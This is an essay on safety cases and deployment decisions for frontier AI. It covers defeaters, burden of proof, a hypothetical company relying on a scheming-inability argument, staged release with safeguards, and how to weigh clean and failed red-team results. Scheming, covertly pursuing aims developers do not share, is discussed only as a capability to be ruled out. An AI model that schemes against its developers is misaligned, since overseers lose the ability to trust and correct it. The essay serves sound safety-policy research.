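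In their example, the argument relies on detecting every new kind of attack within a day. The defeater is that victims may not notice or disclose attacks that quickly. This seems likely, since attackers sometimes exploit a weakness for a long time before anyone finds out. If that doubt stands and is serious, the whole case fails, but if it is minor, the developer can record it as a residual risk and explicitly accept it.

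The burden of proof is on the developer. If the verdict on whether a model has a capability is unsettled or conflicting, a safety case that relies on the model lacking that capability is unsupported. The safety case should also record whether the verdict was unsettled or conflicting, because the right test to run depends on which it was.

Barrett and colleagues also calculated that, in a fragment with seven components, each component needed a probability of 99.3% to give 95% confidence in the fragment's main claim, assuming the components were independent. They doubt that anyone could reach such figures for claims about the future. The required confidence rises with the possible harm, as Rudner argued. Standards for cars and aircraft software specify how much assurance engineers need, but there is no such standard for frontier AI.

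*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) shows how a team might handle mixed evidence, using an imagined company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write its product code. The company's safety case borrows Google DeepMind's argument that the model isn't capable enough to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims that its developers don't share).

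Part of the evidence compares the model with people on five tasks. The comparison reverses on two of them, and the human scores are noisy. The team lists this as an open defeater of moderate severity, one of 18 in its table. Under a coding rule, those two tasks wouldn't count if the reversals could be chance, but the evidence would conflict if they are real.

The team doesn't think the open defeater is enough to reject the case. It says many of its 18 doubts would defeat a case that relied only on the model's inability, but RobotCorp's case also relies on controls such as physical limits on the robots and checks on the agent's code. The evidence for those controls doesn't exist yet, so the team changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more work on the controls and the evidence. It admits that it hasn't compared the cost of that work with the benefit of using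 the agent, a comparison that a value-of-information analysis would provide.

RobotCorp also illustrates Jeffrey's point about the vet and the doctor. It considers any death, more than one casualty, or a loss of more than $10 million unacceptable. Google DeepMind's argument concerned "severe harm", which outside reviewers took to mean harm costing more than $1 billion. So evidence that is good enough for the developer may be far too weak for a customer using the same model.

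### Releasing before the trial is finished

Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too little time for a human trial. In a post for METR, Righetti argues that companies can run these trials alongside releases and use benchmarks for each new model. This is acceptable only if a release is meaningfully reversible. If a company keeps a model on its own servers and a later trial finds greater danger than expected, it can tighten the safeguards. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The argument fails if the company can't withdraw the model, if the stakes are too high, or if the next trial is too far away.

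The invented costs can show the value of being able to reverse a deployment decision. Suppose the model has a 0.3 probability of having the capability, costs build up evenly over its life, and a perfect trial takes the first quarter of that life.

| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Release without safeguards and never change this | 15 |
| Keep safeguards throughout | 10 |
| Release without safeguards, then add them if the trial finds the capability | 6 |
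| Release with safeguards, then remove them if the trial doesn't find it | 4.75 |

A trial during the release is useful only if the company can act on the result. If the company publishes the model's weights (the files needed to run it), other people can keep copies and remove the safeguards, so the trial has to come before the release.

Starting with safeguards gives the lowest loss here, but the company must have them ready on the day of release. Righetti recommends building them before any trial shows an urgent need, because good classifiers can take months to develop. Using them early also lets developers reduce the number of harmless requests the classifiers block. If this reduced the loss safeguards cause from 10 to 5, they would be worth using above a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.2.

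The reversibility argument has a gap, because withdrawing a model does not undo harm that has already happened or remove knowledge that someone has already gained from it. An expected harm of 50 could also mean either many small incidents or a small chance of a catastrophe. Righetti's condition about the stakes covers this in principle, but companies would have to say what stakes are too high.

### Could "conflicting" become an excuse?

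A company with an if-then commitment to add safeguards could do nothing, arguing that because the evidence conflicts, nobody has shown that the condition holds. Companies might even have a reason to create conflicting evidence. Douglas describes how an industry-sponsored re-reading of the dioxin slides in the 1990s helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

A company doesn't need a "conflicting" verdict as an excuse to deploy a model, because it could cite only the favourable study. Reporting the verdict at least requires it to list the evidence on the other side. But the verdict doesn't settle whether to deploy, and a policy that covers only clear cases leaves that choice to the company. Companies should therefore decide in advance what they will do after each verdict, including "conflicting" and "unsettled", and explain any departure from that plan in writing.

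*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes justifying a deployment as documenting and validating the reasons for it. Documents alone may not be enough. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the reviewers report that they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as research. If a report doesn't connect its evidence to a decision, outsiders can't tell whether the company used conflicting results as an excuse for that decision.

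### Could one weak result block a release?

The opposite worry is that critics could stop any release with one bad study or one doubt. In Belnap's logic, once a claim has the value Both, meaning it has been reported as both true and false, later studies can't undo that. In Assurance 2.0, one unanswered defeater leaves the top claim unsupported.

The coding rule already deals with much of this, because a small study with a wide interval doesn't count for or against a claim. Doubts about an argument need a similar filter. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form on which a challenger gives the reason for a doubt, its assumptions, the part of the system it concerns and its severity. They argue that nobody can properly evaluate or rebut a challenge without a stated reason. The form also records any remaining risk and the events that should prompt another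 review. They based it on a review of 46 papers and have so far tried it on only two case studies, so it isn't clear how well it would stop a determined objector.

How much a contrary result should matter also depends on the claim. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares a clean safety test with a single reproduced failure. If the harm rate at issue is 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as one observed harm. At low enough rates, the single failure is stronger evidence.

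A simple calculation, which treats the prompts as a random sample, shows why the claim matters so much.

| Claim about harmful answers | No harmful answers in 520 prompts | One harmful answer in 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The model never gives them | consistent with the claim but can't establish it | refutes the claim |
| The rate is below 1 in 100 | strong support | fairly strong support |
| The rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | almost no support | some evidence against |

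If the true rate of harmful answers were 1 in 100, a tester would see none about 0.5% of the time and at most one about 3.4% of the time. If the rate were 1 in 10,000, a tester would see none about 95% of the time, but that result would also be common at rates several times higher. One harmful answer therefore shouldn't stop the release of a model whose developer claims only that such answers are rare, provided each one does limited damage. If a single answer could contribute to a catastrophe, the developer needs a much stronger claim, and one harmful answer is a serious problem for that claim.

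The burden of proof a developer requires should vary in the same way from claim to claim. Douglas points out that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid sending home someone who is having a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

| Claim | What the company wants to do | If the verdict is conflicting or unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous capability | leave out safeguards | keep the safeguards |
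| The safeguards stop determined attackers | release the model widely | limit access and keep testing |
| The model is dangerous enough to withdraw | withdraw a widely used product | add cheaper precautions first, unless the possible harm is extreme |
| The model writes better code than a rival's | advertise it | don't make the claim |

Under these rules, a weak study isn't enough on its own to force a company to withdraw a product or to let it drop its safeguards. The hardest cases involve both a very large precaution and a very large possible harm, such as a long pause in training to guard against a small chance of catastrophe. The break-even probability may then be far lower than any test can measure, and people will disagree about the costs as well as the evidence.
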